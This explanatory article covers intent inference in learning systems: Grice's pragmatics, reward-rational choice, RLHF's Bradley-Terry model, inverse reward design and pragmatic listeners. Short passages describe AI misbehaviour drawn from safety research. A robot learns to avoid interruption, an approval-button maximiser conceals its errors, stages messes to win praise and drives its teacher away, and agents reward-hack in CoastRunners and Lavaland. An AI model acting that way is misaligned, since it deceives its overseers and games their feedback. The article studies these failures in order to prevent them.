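# How a learning system infers what its principal means by instructions and feedback

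## What does it mean to treat a signal as evidence of intent?

A system that learns from people receives signals such as commands, labels, rewards and corrections, and sometimes the only signal is the absence of a correction. The system's principal is the person or organisation whose intentions it should serve. To infer intent, the system treats the principal's signals as evidence of what the principal wants, and acts on that estimate instead of on the signals themselves. The theory draws on the philosophy of language, which studies how hearers work out what a speaker means, and on reward learning, the branch of machine learning that estimates people's goals from what they do. Much of the mathematics comes from work on robots. Developers of language models now face the same problem, because they too train systems on labels and rewards and then use them to handle requests that leave much unsaid.

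### Three uses of the word "stop"

Suppose a household robot is crossing a carpet when its owner says "stop". The robot could halt, wait until the owner lets it go on, and cross the same carpet in the same way tomorrow. Some researchers want an off switch to work this way. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) seeks ways to keep a learning agent from coming to prevent or invite interruptions. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the Alignment Forum, restates the aim as an agent that does not learn from interruptions at all. The post shows that deleting every episode that contained an interruption, the obvious method, can bias the agent, because the remaining episodes are no longer a fair sample of where its actions lead. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard method that values each action on the assumption that the agent will act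 as well as it can afterwards, already has the property they wanted. Sarsa, a related method that values each action by what the agent actually does next, needs only a small change.

Often a system only needs to halt and then resume. *Tripwire* (2026) describes robot agents that write their own triggers for halting. In one run, a person who is mopping comes within 0.3 metres of the robot's base, and the robot backs out of the way and then resumes its job. The person was not telling the robot anything about that job.

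The robot could also treat "stop" as a loss of points and learn to lose fewer. Plain reinforcement learning would handle it this way, since the agent tries things out and keeps doing whatever raises its total numerical reward. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets nothing. Going out is then worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody wanted to teach it. The robot on the carpet might similarly learn to cross when the owner is out.

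Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, describes more tricks available to a learner that maximises presses of an approval button. It can learn slowly on purpose to prolong the praise, conceal its mistakes, or secretly make a mess and collect the praise for cleaning it up. If the teacher mostly disapproves, it can make the lessons so unpleasant that the teacher leaves. Cederborg suggests that designers consider their own reaction to such tricks. Designers who are pleased did want a maximiser of button presses, while those who are annoyed wanted a system that does what the teacher would like, but wrongly assumed that maximising the number of presses would produce one.

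A robot told to "stop" could halt and also infer what its owner wants from when and where the owner said it. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to pushes. Robots had traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and returned to their original behaviour once it ended, but the paper treats it as an observation about how the robot should be doing its task. A Robohub article on the same line of work explains that people often intervene because the robot is doing something wrong, and that if they had to intervene, the robot's objective was not quite right. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends this reasoning to the off switch. A person who switches a robot off in a panic stops it for now and also gives it evidence that whatever it was about to do was very bad.

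Cederborg's survey argues that every algorithm that learns from a teacher relies on some interpretation of the teacher, stated or not, so treating a signal as evidence is not an optional addition to a simpler kind of learning that involves no interpretation. A robot that learns nothing from "stop" still relies on the assumption that the word applies only to that moment, which is right for the person with the mop and probably wrong for the owner.

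### Signs and communications

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes two ways in which one thing can mean another. The first is natural meaning, as when spots mean measles. Nobody has to intend anything for the spots to mean this, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots did not mean measles. The second is nonnatural meaning, as when three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. The rings still mean this even if the conductor has miscounted and there are empty seats.

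On Grice's analysis of nonnatural meaning, a person means something by an act if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. The recognition has to give the audience a reason to respond, not merely trigger a response. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene intends the detective to draw a conclusion, but he hasn't told the detective anything, because he doesn't intend the detective to recognize his intention. A child who feels faint may let its mother see how pale it is, hoping that she will help. Even if she recognizes this hope, the case doesn't qualify, because the pallor would have alarmed her anyway. Grice also compares two policemen who each stop a car. One stands in its way, and the driver would brake whatever they thought he was doing there. The other waves, which works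 only if the driver understands that he wants the car to stop.

A household robot encounters both kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Someone took the trouble to arrange them, so someone presumably cares, but nobody arranged them to inform a robot. They call such information leaked, as opposed to purposefully communicated. The instruction "stop" is purposefully communicated, like the policeman's wave. From leaked evidence, a system can infer only what the person was trying to get done, whereas from a communication it can also infer what the person was trying to convey, and can expect the person to have chosen the words accordingly.

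Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how hearers use that expectation. They assume that the speaker is cooperating by contributing what the shared purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice expressed this as maxims: give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, do not say what you believe is false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Suppose a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply mentions only a location, but it would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage was, or at least might be, open with petrol to sell, so the driver takes that to be part of the message. Hearers also infer meaning from omissions. If a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy post by praising only his English and his attendance, the reader concludes that the pupil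 is no good at philosophy, because the teacher knew that more was wanted and could have supplied it.

This also applies outside conversation. Grice pointed out that a person who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. He wanted the scheme to cover directing other people's actions as well as informing them, so it applies to commands. "Stop" conventionally means that the robot should cease moving. But the owner did not say it in the hallway or on the tiles. If she is being relevant, something about the carpet or the moment probably prompted her, perhaps mud on the wheels, the noise, or a toy in the robot's path. Grice expected this indeterminacy and held that when several explanations would each fit the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, what she implied is an open list of those alternatives.

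The assumption can also fail. Speakers may quietly break a maxim and mislead, or may decline to cooperate. Grice was also unsure what entitles hearers to make the assumption. One answer, which he called dull but adequate, is that people do behave this way. He hoped to show that behaving this way is rational for anyone who cares about the aims of communication, but admitted that he did not know whether this could be shown. If the entitlement rests only on how people are observed to behave, it may not extend to robots, because people may not talk to machines as they talk to each other.

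### Saying, meaning, wanting

Even a robot that understood its owner perfectly might not do what she wants. For example, a robot with muddy wheels might be carrying tablets to its owner's father when she calls "stop" and points towards the hall. She has forgotten that the hall has a pale rug, and she does not know that the tablets are overdue.

| | In this case | A robot guided by this alone |
|---|---|---|
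| What she says | Cease moving | Stands on the carpet in a patch of mud |
| What she means | Go round by the hall | Drives over the pale rug |
| What she wants | No mud on any carpet or rug | Backs off and cleans its wheels first |
| What she would want on reflection | The tablets delivered at once | Carries on, and cleans up afterwards |

Each row calls for different behaviour, so any two of the four can differ. They usually agree, which is why people can mostly treat them as the same. Grice's 1957 analysis already distinguishes meaning from wanting, though this may seem the weakest of the distinctions. If I give a man some information to get him to do something, what I hope he will do is not part of what I meant by my words.

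Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six candidates for what a system should serve and finds problems with nearly all of them. A system that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Similarly, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Expressed intentions are better, and Gabriel approves of researchers' efforts to close the gap between instruction and intention, though he thinks this may require a full model of language and the culture behind it. But people can intend foolish and harmful things, and a fast system will also encounter situations about which its principal never formed an intention.

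One way to infer what people want is from their revealed preferences, the preferences their behaviour shows. This evidence is accessible, but many different goals would explain the same behaviour, and the record includes few emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, or want little because they have never had much. Cederborg imagines a teacher eating candy in front of the television. A learner that concluded the teacher's goal was to damage her teeth, and found a quicker way to do it, would have misunderstood something fundamental. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient. An alternative is to use informed preferences, which are what the principal would want if she were rational and had the facts. To infer these, a designer has to correct the observed preferences, so the method no longer rests on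 observation alone. A well-informed person can also still want to hurt somebody.

Gabriel's last two candidates, the principal's interest and values, do not depend on her will. Her interest is what is objectively good for her, but stealing might be in her interest. Values are what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. He prefers values, partly because principles can let the principal direct the system while limiting what she may direct it to do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects, with some justification, that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences themselves as evidence. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is informative about these and can stand in for them, but should not be the target.

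A system cannot use inference to choose between these targets. Gabriel argues that people may be mistaken in what they do and believe, so no amount of data about their choices settles what a system ought to aim at. Once someone has chosen a target, the system can use inference to move from the top row of the table towards the lower ones, and each step down requires further assumptions about the person.

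### The inference in one line

To make such assumptions explicit, researchers represent what the principal wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number, higher for what she likes better. Given a reward function, the system can search for the policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that scores highest. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system tries to maximise the rewards it receives. In reward learning, the reward function is unknown, and a reward from the principal, such as a press of an approval button, is one more signal about it.

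Bayes' rule describes how a signal *s* should change the system's beliefs about the reward function *r*:

P(*r* | *s*) ∝ P(*s* | *r*) × P(*r*)

The last term is the prior, the probability the system gave *r* before the signal came. P(*s* | *r*) is the likelihood, the probability that a person who wanted *r* would give this signal. Multiplying the two for each candidate and rescaling the results to add up to one (∝ means "is proportional to") gives the posterior, the probability of *r* given the signal. An owner who minds mud on the carpet is quite likely to say "stop" at this point, and one who does not mind is much less likely to, so hearing "stop" raises the probability that the owner minds. Jeon and colleagues give a formula for the likelihood that covers the off switch and many other signals.

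The system's model of the person enters through the likelihood, and most of the difficulty lies there. If the owner shouts "stop" at every machine she sees, the word is equally probable whatever she wants, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot is right to halt and learn nothing. If the system wrongly assumes that she speaks carefully, it will draw false conclusions. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. In Cederborg's view, every interpretation of a real teacher that anyone can implement is wrong, though some are less wrong than others. Whether a signal warrants an inference to intent must therefore depend partly on how wrong the model can be before the owner would be better off with a robot that simply stops.

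## How does a system turn a signal into evidence?

To apply Bayes' rule, a robot that hears "stop" needs to know how likely its owner was to say it under each goal she might have. The designer has to derive these probabilities from a theory of how people choose. Jeon and colleagues propose one called reward-rational choice. They treat every signal as a choice from a set of things the person could have done, and assume that she usually picks whatever leads to the robot behaviour she likes best.

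### From options to probabilities

The designer starts by listing the options the person could have chosen, which make up the choice set. Sometimes the person sees them all, for instance when a researcher plays her two clips of a robot and asks which is better. More often the designer has to guess them. A person who switches off a robot could have left it running, so her choice set has two options. A person who demonstrates a task chooses from every movement she could have made, far too many to show her. Guessing the choice set lets the system use these signals, but the guess may be wrong.

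The designer then links each option to something the robot would do. A reward function scores behaviour, so the robot can't score a word or a button press until it knows what behaviour it stands for. Jeon and colleagues call this link the grounding function and write it ψ. Pressing the off switch stands for what the robot has done so far followed by staying still, while leaving the switch alone stands for the path the robot was about to take. The robot can therefore infer from a press that the person would rather it stay where it is than finish that path.

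The probability that a person who wants *r* chooses option *c* is then

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β × *r*(ψ(*c′*)))

The numerator depends on the reward of the behaviour that *c* leads to. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every option *c′* in the choice set, so that the probabilities sum to one. Where an option could lead to several behaviours, as a vague command could, the formula uses their average reward. The resulting probability is the likelihood used in Bayes' rule. If several signals arrive, the robot multiplies their probabilities, each calculated with its own β, assuming that the signals are independent given the person's goal.

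The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes to pick the best option every time. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse one. Psychologists and economists have long used choice models of this form, and Jeon and colleagues add another justification. They imagine a person who settles for what is good enough, so that on average she falls short of the best option by a fixed amount. Of the many patterns of choice that would produce that average, the exponential one has the highest entropy, which means it adds no other assumptions about her. Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. The formula is therefore a sensible default for a designer who knows how far people fall short on average but nothing else about their mistakes, though the derivation isn't evidence that real mistakes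 follow the formula.

### The carpet in numbers

Suppose the robot on the carpet considers only two goals its owner might have. She wants speed under goal A, and speed without touching the carpet under goal B. Continuing across is worth 2 under A and −1 under B, and stopping is worth 0 under both. Before she speaks, the robot assigns each goal a probability of 1/2.

If she can only say "stop" or stay silent, and β is 1, an owner with goal A says "stop" with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. An owner with goal B says it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Dividing 0.73 by the sum of the two gives goal B a probability of about 0.86. Silence would also have been evidence, lowering the probability of goal B to about 0.23. If she says "stop" again at another carpet with the same rewards, the probability of goal B rises to about 0.97.

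Now suppose she could also have said "go round", which is worth 1 under A and 2 under B.

| What she could have done | β | Chance of "stop" under A | Chance of "stop" under B | Belief in B after "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "stop" or nothing | 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Say "stop" or nothing | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Say "stop", "go round" or nothing | 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

With β at 0.2, the robot treats its owner as much less reliable and so learns little from the word. But β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by five would bring the belief back to 0.86, because β always appears multiplied by a reward.

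In the last row the owner is as reliable as in the first and also says "stop", yet the robot learns almost nothing about the carpet. An owner who minds the carpet now has a better option, "go round", so "stop" is little evidence that she minds it. "Go round" would have raised B to about 0.78. What a signal means therefore depends on what else the person could have said, as it did in Grice's letter of recommendation.

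As β grows, the belief in B moves back towards one half, because "stop" falls short of the best option by 2 under either goal. A highly reliable owner would hardly ever say "stop" if she had either goal. If she does say it, a sensible designer would suspect that she wants something that neither A nor B describes, perhaps to save a toy in the robot's path.

Extra options can also make a signal more informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off as it crossed a grid containing lava. In one layout, every available correction ran through the lava, so the person switched the robot off. A robot that took the rejected corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the robot's path instead of switching it off, and the robot inferred that reaching the goal mattered. Jeon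 and colleagues call this choice between kinds of signal the meta-choice, and advise designers to ignore it where people make it carelessly.

### Six signals in one scheme

Many kinds of signal fit the same formula once the designer has settled on the options and what each stands for.

| Signal | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any path she could have shown | That path |
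| Comparison | Either of two paths | That path |
| Correction by pushing | Any push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the point she pushed it to |
| Switching off | Off, or leaving the robot alone | Standing still from now on, or the planned path |
| Command | Any instruction that suits the task | A path picked at random from those that fit the words |
| Hand-written reward | Any reward function she could have written | What the robot would do with it in the training environment |

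The other commands a person could have given matter as much as the alternatives did in the carpet example. A robot that never moves obeys "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay put would have said that instead. Jeon and colleagues note that the formula in the row for commands matches a standard model of how listeners reason about speakers.

The scheme's authors had to alter some earlier methods to make them fit, and they don't expect it to cover every kind of signal. Designers can also model the same signal in different ways. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) keeps the model of the off switch as a choice between halting and continuing along the path still to come. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, simulates stops from the losses the robot has already accumulated.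 A person who says "stop" because she has had enough is telling the robot about its past behaviour, while one who sees a vase ahead is telling it about its plan, so the robot would attribute the stop to different actions under the two models.

The scheme also lets a robot ask next for the kind of signal it expects to learn most from. When Jeon and colleagues tried this on grid worlds, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for settling details. But that order depends on the person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that comparisons teach more than demonstrations when the person makes very poor choices, even if β is the same for both. The paper also found that fitting β to data for each kind of signal works better than assuming a default value, and that overestimating β can do serious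 harm.

### The same formula in language models

Developers of language models rely on the comparison row. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives every answer a number, to account for their choices. With two options, the formula becomes

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

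Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default way to train reward models on paired preferences. The first row of the carpet table uses the same calculation, with "stop" and silence as the two options.

Comparisons suit large models because the normaliser has only two terms, and the developer can compute both. Developers simplify further by searching for the one reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, instead of keeping a probability for every candidate. This gives them a usable score for each answer but doesn't show which other reward functions would have explained the choices equally well.

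*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) identifies two assumptions in the simple formula: that only the difference between two rewards matters, and that someone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* will probably prefer *a* to *c*. People violate both in practice. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) question the practice of giving β one fixed value, which treats every annotator as equally reliable on every question. They had a language model estimate how likely each chosen answer was to reflect a known cognitive bias, and lowered β for choices where bias seemed likely.

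To test this, Horter and colleagues trained models on questions where simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, but less than 2% of the time after training with a fixed β, whichever value they tried. The formula predicts this result because, with any positive β, it treats the answer preferred by a three-to-one majority as the better one. With an adjustable β, the model reached 67.6%. Much of that gain comes from the judge. Compared with a fixed β, the adjustment raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for those it could barely detect. A varying β helps when the developer already has some way to tell good choices from bad ones.

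### Reading a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a reward function, the signal in the last row of the table, is only evidence of what its designer wants, even though it looks like an exact statement of it. She wrote the function with certain environments in mind and checked that it worked there. The paper's central assumption is that the more she truly likes the behaviour a reward function produces in the training environment, the more likely she is to write it. Her choice therefore doesn't depend on what the function would do in other environments.

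Let *r̃* be the reward she wrote, *r* a candidate for what she really wants, and V(*r*, *r̃*) the average score that *r* gives to the robot's behaviour in the training environment when the robot pursues *r̃*. Then

P(*r* | *r̃*) ∝ exp(β × V(*r*, *r̃*)) / Z(*r*) × P(*r*)

Z(*r*) = Σ exp(β × V(*r*, *r′*))

where the sum runs over every reward function *r′* that she could have written. Z(*r*) is the normaliser from the general formula, and the robot can't drop it, because it differs from one candidate to the next. Without it, a candidate that gave every behaviour a high score would look like an excellent explanation of whatever she wrote. Dividing by Z(*r*) removes that advantage and leaves the question of how much better her function did, by the lights of *r*, than the others she could have written.

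In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those two terrains and never thinks about lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through if it treats her reward as a complete statement of what she wants.

A robot that uses inverse reward design works out which other reward functions would have served Alice equally well in training. There was no lava in training, so a function that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that rewarded it. Alice's choice of reward function therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and the robot's belief about lava stays at its prior. The robot does learn something about grass and dirt, because a function that got those wrong would have made it behave badly in front of her.

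The robot must still decide how to act under this uncertainty. Suppose it thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average treats lava as neutral ground and drives over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on the average discards the uncertainty found by the inference. Instead, they draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior, score each step of a path by the lowest reward any of them gives it, and choose the path with the highest total. The robot then counts lava as −10 and drives around it.

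This kind of caution needs a reference point, because rewards are only better or worse relative to something. If the designer moves the zero point of the features, a robot that maximises average reward behaves as before, but one that plans for the worst case may act differently. The researchers tried several reference points, including the robot's starting position. The average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

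### How well it works

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps called Lavaland, counting how often a robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a sensor for each type of terrain, inverse reward design with cautious planning reliably kept it out of the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally often went in. The method also dealt with a form of reward hacking, in which a system collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Two sensors agreed throughout training, but at test time one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

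They then removed the lava sensor and gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still worked when the designer's reward depended directly on those measurements. It did much worse when her reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the robot evaluated the lava. No person wrote a reward in any of these experiments, so the experiments test whether the inference works if the model of the designer is right.

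In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) recruited 30 participants for grid worlds and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Participants used sliders to set either one reward for all environments or a separate reward for each. When the rewards were separate, the robot treated each as evidence about a common goal and combined them. Setting separate rewards took participants 51.4% less time on average than setting a single one, and in new environments the robot's regret, the reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour, was 69.8% lower.

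Two things contribute to that result. People find it easier to think about one environment at a time, and inverse reward design combines the rewards they write. To separate these effects, the researchers also applied the inference to the single rewards that participants had written for all environments at once. This lowered regret in the grid worlds, though the separate method still did better. This is the more direct evidence that treating a real person's reward as a signal works better than taking it as given. But participants were shown the path their reward should produce, which made the task easier than turning a vague wish into numbers. The advantage of separate design also largely disappeared when every environment contained all the relevant features.

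Sometimes the reward a person writes doesn't contain the information needed to infer what they want. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the $7 nonstop daytime flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight was the best on offer, not how she would feel about a cheap overnight flight. In the paper's method, the assistant chooses which options Alice compares. It offers her two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight, and her answer reveals which of the two flights she prefers, even though she would have bought neither.

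In simulations, small sets of this kind beat inverse reward design with the full set after as few as five questions, although a large set was more informative on the first question. Small sets also make the normaliser easier to compute, because the sum runs over only a handful of functions. However, they can't reveal what Alice thinks of lava, because choosing among reward functions in a training environment gives no information about her view of a feature that never appears there.

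### What stops it from scaling

The normaliser, Z(*r*), is the main obstacle. To compute it exactly, the robot has to go through every reward function the designer could have written and work out how it would behave in the training environment under each one. This is hard even on a small grid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. In one, the robot draws a limited sample of alternative reward functions. In the other, it works out what Alice's reward would make it do in training, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers her goal from those demonstrations. Both still require the robot to solve planning problems during inference. The difficulty extends to reward-rational choice in general, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that practical versions may depend on a finite set of states, rewards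 that are simple weighted sums, or sampling.

The 2017 experiments used such weighted sums, and the method can only find a goal that the prior allows for. If the robot saw terrain as colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue would express what Alice thinks of lava. Cautious planning also becomes a greater problem as the world grows less familiar, because the robot avoids a pot of gold it has never seen for the same reason it avoids lava. The method's inventors expected that the robot would eventually have to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

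Later methods still treat a written reward as imperfect evidence but avoid most of the calculation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from the designer's reward, collects preferences between the resulting behaviour and that of a reference policy, and lowers the reward only where it was too high. On benchmarks built to provoke reward hacking, this did substantially better than learning a reward from preferences alone, which suggests that even a flawed written reward contains useful information. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is closer to cautious planning and trains the policy against a set of plausible rewards. The set includes any reward that correlates well enough with the true one. The designer must decide how much correlation is enough, whereas inverse reward design tries to infer from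 the training environment which rewards remain plausible.

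## What can be inferred when the person is trying to be understood?

The models described so far mostly assume that a person picks whichever option leads to the behaviour she likes best, without considering what the robot will conclude from her choice. This describes someone shoving a robot arm out of her way fairly well, but it fits instructions less well, because people usually choose their words with the hearer in mind. A system that ignores this is a literal reader. A pragmatic reader assumes that the person chose the signal in order to be understood, and it can infer much more if that assumption is right.

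### Three shapes and three messages

John Wentworth's post *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* uses a small example to show how much more can be inferred when a person is trying to be understood. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe". Both know the possible objects and messages.

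Bob first considers only whether each message is true of each object. If he starts with equal probabilities, "round" gives the circle a probability of 1. "Red" gives the triangle and the circle 1/2 each, and "not a pipe" leaves all three objects at 1/3.

Bob then takes into account that Alice chose the message that would give him the best chance of guessing correctly. If she had the circle, she could have said "round", which would have made him certain, so when he hears "red" he can rule out the circle and conclude that she has the triangle. "Red" was her best message for the triangle, since it gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 and "not a pipe" gives it only 1/3. If he hears "not a pipe", he can conclude that she has the square, because she had a better message for each of the other two objects. Bob can now identify the object from any of the three messages, including "not a pipe",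 which carried no information when he took it literally.

Each round of this reasoning is another use of Bayes' rule:

P*ₖ₊₁*(*x* | *m*) ∝ Bestₖ(*m*, *x*) × P₀(*x* | *m*)

P₀ is the literal reading of message *m*. Bestₖ(*m*, *x*) is 1 if no other message would have given object *x* a higher probability in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Bob multiplies by P₀ in every round, instead of by his latest estimate, so that he doesn't count Alice's choice twice. In the second round each object has the same best message as before, so the probabilities stop changing.

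### How people interpret single words

Bob can be certain only because he assumes that Alice never sends a second-best message. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) relaxed this assumption in what is now known as the rational speech acts model. The speaker in this model favours specific words but doesn't always use the most specific one. She uses each true word with a probability proportional to 1 divided by the number of objects it fits. The listener applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities to infer which object she means.

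In Alice's case, "round" fits one object, "red" fits two and "not a pipe" fits three. She would therefore say "red" with probability 0.27 to refer to the circle and 0.6 to refer to the triangle. A listener who hears "red" assigns the triangle a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.27), or about 0.69.

| Message | Literal reading | Speaker who favours specific words | Speaker who always picks the best message |
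|---|---|---|---|
| "Round" | Circle 1 | Circle 1 | Circle 1 |
| "Red" | Triangle 0.50, circle 0.50 | Triangle 0.69, circle 0.31 | Triangle 1 |
| "Not a pipe" | 0.33 each | Square 0.63, triangle 0.25, circle 0.11 | Square 1 |

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online. Participants saw small sets of objects that varied in two ways, such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group heard that a speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object the speaker meant. This second group's bets measured how noticeable each object was, which the model uses as the prior. A third group made the same bet knowing the word.

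The model's predictions for speakers correlated with the first group's average bets at 0.98, and its predictions for listeners correlated with the third group's at 0.99. Some of those predictions were easy because the word fitted only one object or did not fit an object at all. With these predictions of 0 and 100 excluded, the third group's correlation was still 0.87. The bets on the unknown word predicted the third group's bets poorly by themselves (the correlation was 0.19), so the model's accuracy depended on its reasoning about the speaker. These are averages over many people, so they don't show that each person reasoned this way.

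The model has since been extended well beyond single words. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank describe versions in which the listener also reasons about the speaker's goals and use of words, and which account for vagueness, exaggeration, irony and metaphor. All of these versions rely on the speaker being cooperative. Stacy, Yun and colleagues cite earlier findings that two sides can resolve otherwise ambiguous signals when both assume cooperation. A robot has to deal with both kinds of context they distinguish: context from actions, and context from beliefs, where a listener compares a signal with what else the speaker could have said about the world.

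### Why the literal meaning has to come first

Alice and Bob could also settle on other readings. Their reasoning requires only that Alice picks the message that maximises Bob's final probability of the right object, and that Bob assumes she did when he works out his final probabilities. A set of readings that meets both conditions is a fixed point, because neither can do better by changing alone.

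Suppose Bob takes "round" and "red" both to mean the circle, and takes "not a pipe" to mean the triangle or the square with equal probability. If Alice has the triangle, "red" would mislead him, so she says "not a pipe", as he expects. Their choices are consistent with each other, even though Bob now guesses correctly only two times in three. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. Pressing the blue button for a blue object seems natural, but pressing it for a red one would work equally well if both the person and the robot expected it.

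Wentworth's procedure selects one fixed point by starting from the literal meanings. Alice and Bob arrive at the same one if each knows that the other starts there. This is demanding for real people, and Wentworth points out that players of the word game Codenames do not reliably think through many levels of implication. He would prefer to replace the perfect Alice with a rough model of how people really choose their words. He hopes that a system that starts with a roughly correct model could correct its own errors, perhaps even by treating its source code as a message. He concedes that the idea solves almost none of the core problems of alignment, since someone still has to supply that model and a way of pointing to human values.

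Abram Demski raises a more basic objection in "Signalling & Simulacra", a post in his Alignment Forum sequence *Pointing at Normativity*. It concerns the common Bayesian view that a signal means whatever a receiver can infer from it. The post builds on Zack Davis's *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, which imagines someone who says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. On the Bayesian view, "dog" seems to mean something that is a dog with probability 0.8, and nobody has lied.

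Demski adds that the view can't separate what a sentence literally means from what it implies. If Alice wonders why she never sees Cedrick any more and Bob replies that Cedrick is married now, she will infer that the marriage is somehow the reason. Bob didn't say that, but on this view it is as much a part of the meaning as the fact that Cedrick is married. In examples with coloured shapes, both players also start with the concepts of a square and a triangle, and where those concepts came from is left unexplained.

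A system that is supposed to do what its principal means still needs to distinguish literal content from implications. In a comment on Wentworth's post, the critic agrees that such a system should take implications into account. But Bob needs the literal meanings before he can start, and the theory doesn't explain how he gets them. A principal who says "I mean that literally" also needs a listener who can tell the two apart.

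### Showing and doing

People can also teach through what they do. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people teaching a task with people simply carrying it out. Its model of a teacher has the same structure as the model of Alice. The teacher imagines an observer who thinks she is just doing the task, and picks the path that would lead that observer to infer the right reward function. To teach even numbers, for instance, she would choose 2, 18 and 202 over 2, 2 and 2, although both sets contain only even numbers.

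In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online, one of whom was later excluded because of missing data, moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The other half were showing the goal to a partner, who would see their moves but not know the goal, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did afterwards. For two of the goals, one route was more revealing than the other. For example, someone going to the top right corner who went right first would seem at first to be going to the bottom right corner, but someone who went up first would not. Out of three attempts at each of these two goals, people who were showing the goal took the revealing route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for the others.

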